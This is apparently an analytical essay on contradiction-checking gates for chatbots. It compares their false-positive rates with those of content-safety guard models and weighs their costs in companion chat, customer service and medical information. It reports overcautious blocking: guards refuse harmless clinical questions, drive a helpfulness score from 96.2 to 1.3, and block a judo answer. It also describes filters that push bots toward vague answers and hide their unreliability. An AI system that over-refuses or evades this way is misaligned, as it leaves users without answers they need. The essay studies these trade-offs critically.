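A reply that asserts nothing can't contradict anything, so a gate passes vague replies more often than specific ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of a bot's drafts are specific and half vague, and the gate flags 30% of the specific ones and 5% of the vague ones. If the system redraws until a draft passes, the share of vague replies rises from 50% to about 58%. Re-ranking could raise it much further, because the vaguest candidates would tend to get the lowest contradiction scores. The effect would also build up if the operator trained the generator on the drafts that passed.

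This drawback is supported only by argument so far, because none of the studies above compared how much a bot asserts with and without a gate. The comparison would be easy, since ABC-Eval already has labels for replies that use facts, share something about the bot's life or express its preferences. An operator could count these replies before and after switching the gate on.

User ratings would be a poor way to detect the drift. Finch and colleagues found that such informative replies were poor predictors of conversation quality, and Zheng and colleagues found that people reacted fairly well to deliberately vague answers. The drift may therefore do little harm in small talk. But a bank customer who asks about a fee and is told only that fees vary doesn't get the answer they need, whether or not they complain.

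### How often content-safety filters block good replies

Filters for harmful content have the same trade-off, and researchers have tested them more thoroughly. Because these filters detect harm rather than contradiction, their error rates can't predict those of a contradiction filter, but they do show how much error operators tolerate in other filters.

In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran four guard models on 1,000 harmless and 1,100 dangerous clinical questions. PGuard's developers ran it on replies from ordinary text traffic.

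| Filter | What it checked | Good items wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DECODE, its creators' conversations | Replies, for contradiction | about 22% |
| DECODE, ABC-Eval conversations | Replies, for contradiction | 10.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Clinical questions, for harm | 7.4% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Clinical questions, for harm | 5.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | Clinical questions, for harm | 3.8% |
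| OpenAI's moderation model | Clinical questions, for harm | 0.2% |
| PGuard variants | Replies in benign traffic, for harm | 2.3–2.8% |

The PGuard figures are averages over two very different sources. The filter stopped only 0.1% to 0.2% of replies to a standard set of instructions, but 4.4% to 5.4% of replies in real conversations from WildChat. DECODE's rate of 22% is more than four times even the WildChat figure.

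OpenAI's moderation model wrongly blocked two of the 1,000 harmless questions but caught 46% of the dangerous ones, while the other three models each caught more than 90%. If 1% of queries were dangerous, about 12% of Llama Guard's blocks would be correct, compared with about 70% for OpenAI's model. The 70% figure is uncertain because it rests on only two errors. An operator might accept 12% precision to keep someone from learning how to poison a relative, but it is much harder to accept when the filter is only stopping a chatbot from contradicting itself about whether it likes fish.

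Li and colleagues also found a harm that false positive rates don't measure. Without a guard, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe responses to 1.6% of the dangerous queries. It scored 96.2 out of 100 for safe helpfulness, which measures whether a response avoids harmful detail and still offers useful guidance. Llama Guard cut the unsafe responses to 0.1%, but the helpfulness score fell to 1.3 because the guard blocked nearly everything before the model could respond tactfully. A contradiction gate with one fixed fallback would similarly discard useful advice when a draft contains a small contradiction.

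In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, checking answers as well as questions reduced the number of harmful prompts answered from 47 to 40 out of 720, but raised the number of harmless prompts refused from 4 to 10 out of 250. One of the blocked answers was about how to choke an opponent in judo.

### Companion chat, customer service and medical information

For a companion chatbot, the ratio probably doesn't reach 3.2 if the gate sends a canned reply. Contradictions spoil the illusion of talking to someone, but so do evasions, and some evasions are worse. If a user says that their dog has died and the gate replaces a kind reply with "Let's talk about something else", that does much more harm than an inconsistent backstory would. Wrongly blocking a reply does less harm if the gate redraws it instead. Small talk has many acceptable replies, so a new draft is usually nearly as good as the blocked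 one, and a second's delay matters little. Because replies are so easy to replace, a gate can be worthwhile here even if contradictions aren't very harmful.

In customer service, the ratio depends on what the reply is about. Suppose a blocked reply is replaced by a handover to an employee, which costs $5 more than letting a good draft through. Suppose also that one customer in ten acts on a contradiction about a fee and loses $100. A missed contradiction then costs $10 on average, so blocking it saves $5, the same amount lost by blocking a good draft. The ratio is 1, and the DECODE gate does more harm than good. If those customers each lose $650, roughly the sum in the Air Canada case, the ratio is 12, which would justify even DECODE's default threshold. A gate could therefore save money on replies about refunds, deadlines and large charges, but not on most others. It would still have to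 let acknowledged corrections through.

Missed contradictions do the most harm in medical information, but wrongly blocked replies can also do the most harm there. Suppose a bot first says that a headache is probably a migraine. The user then mentions a stiff neck and confusion, and the bot drafts advice to go to hospital immediately. The filter may mistake that draft for a contradiction, and delaying it could be fatal. Because both harms rise together, the harm of a miss need not be large relative to the harm of a wrong block, so medical information doesn't necessarily need the strictest filter.

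A model's earlier position is also not always better than its later one. In the clinical test by Guo and colleagues, many models that had rightly declined to choose a diagnosis then switched to correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate, which reached 50%. A filter that blocked every such switch would be about as likely to block a correct diagnosis as a wrong one.

The direction of the change is a better guide to how much harm each error does. If the bot's new advice is less cautious than its old advice, such as when it withdraws a recommendation to see a doctor, a miss could be disastrous, while a wrongful block leaves the patient with a possibly unnecessary appointment. The miss could easily be more than 11 times as harmful as the block, or even more than the 42 or so times that would justify catching 95% of contradictions. If the new advice is more cautious, blocking it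 is the more harmful error, so the gate should let it through. A detector that scores only contradiction can't distinguish these cases, so a medical gate would also need to judge urgency. Its fallback should give safe directions, such as where to get urgent help, because a bare refusal would repeat the collapse in helpfulness that Li and colleagues measured.

### The best argument for strict blocking

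A defender of strict blocking can argue that wrongly blocked replies affect how people see the assistant's other answers less than missed contradictions do. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, refusals didn't significantly change people's satisfaction with the other answers or how accurate they thought those answers were, but unreliable answers made people less willing to believe the assistant in later rounds.

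This could lift the ratio above the break-even point even if a contradiction is no worse in itself than a canned reply. If each contradiction takes a third off the value of the next ten replies because the user no longer knows what to believe, it does as much harm as losing 3.3 good replies. A false positive does as much harm as losing one, or less with redrawing. Someone who holds this view can accept that three quarters of DECODE's flags were wrong and still want the filter.

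It is uncertain how much distrust spreads from one contradiction to later replies. The participants who lost faith in the assistant had received feedback on its answers, which is a much clearer signal than two conflicting remarks about a job. Many users may not notice a contradiction, in which case it can't reduce their trust. An experiment could settle this by putting one unflagged contradiction in some conversations and a canned reply in others, then measuring how much people believe the next ten replies.

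### The best argument against it

If a chatbot contradicts itself in only 1% of replies, a filter with GPT-5's error rates is worth using only if a contradiction is about nine times as bad as a lost reply. The ratings and trust experiments don't suggest a ratio that high for ordinary conversation.

A deeper objection to filtering factual bots is that even a perfect detector would make them more consistent without making them more accurate. If users trust a bot less after seeing it contradict itself, that hurts the operator but may protect the users, because the bot really is unreliable. People are already slow to draw that conclusion. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, when participants disagreed with the assistant designed to be unhelpful, they still went with its answer 61% of the time on the final question, after four rounds of feedback.

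A contradiction is one of the few signs of error that a user can spot without looking anything up. If a bank's chatbot gives two different fees, the customer knows to check. A filter that blocks the second answer removes that warning.
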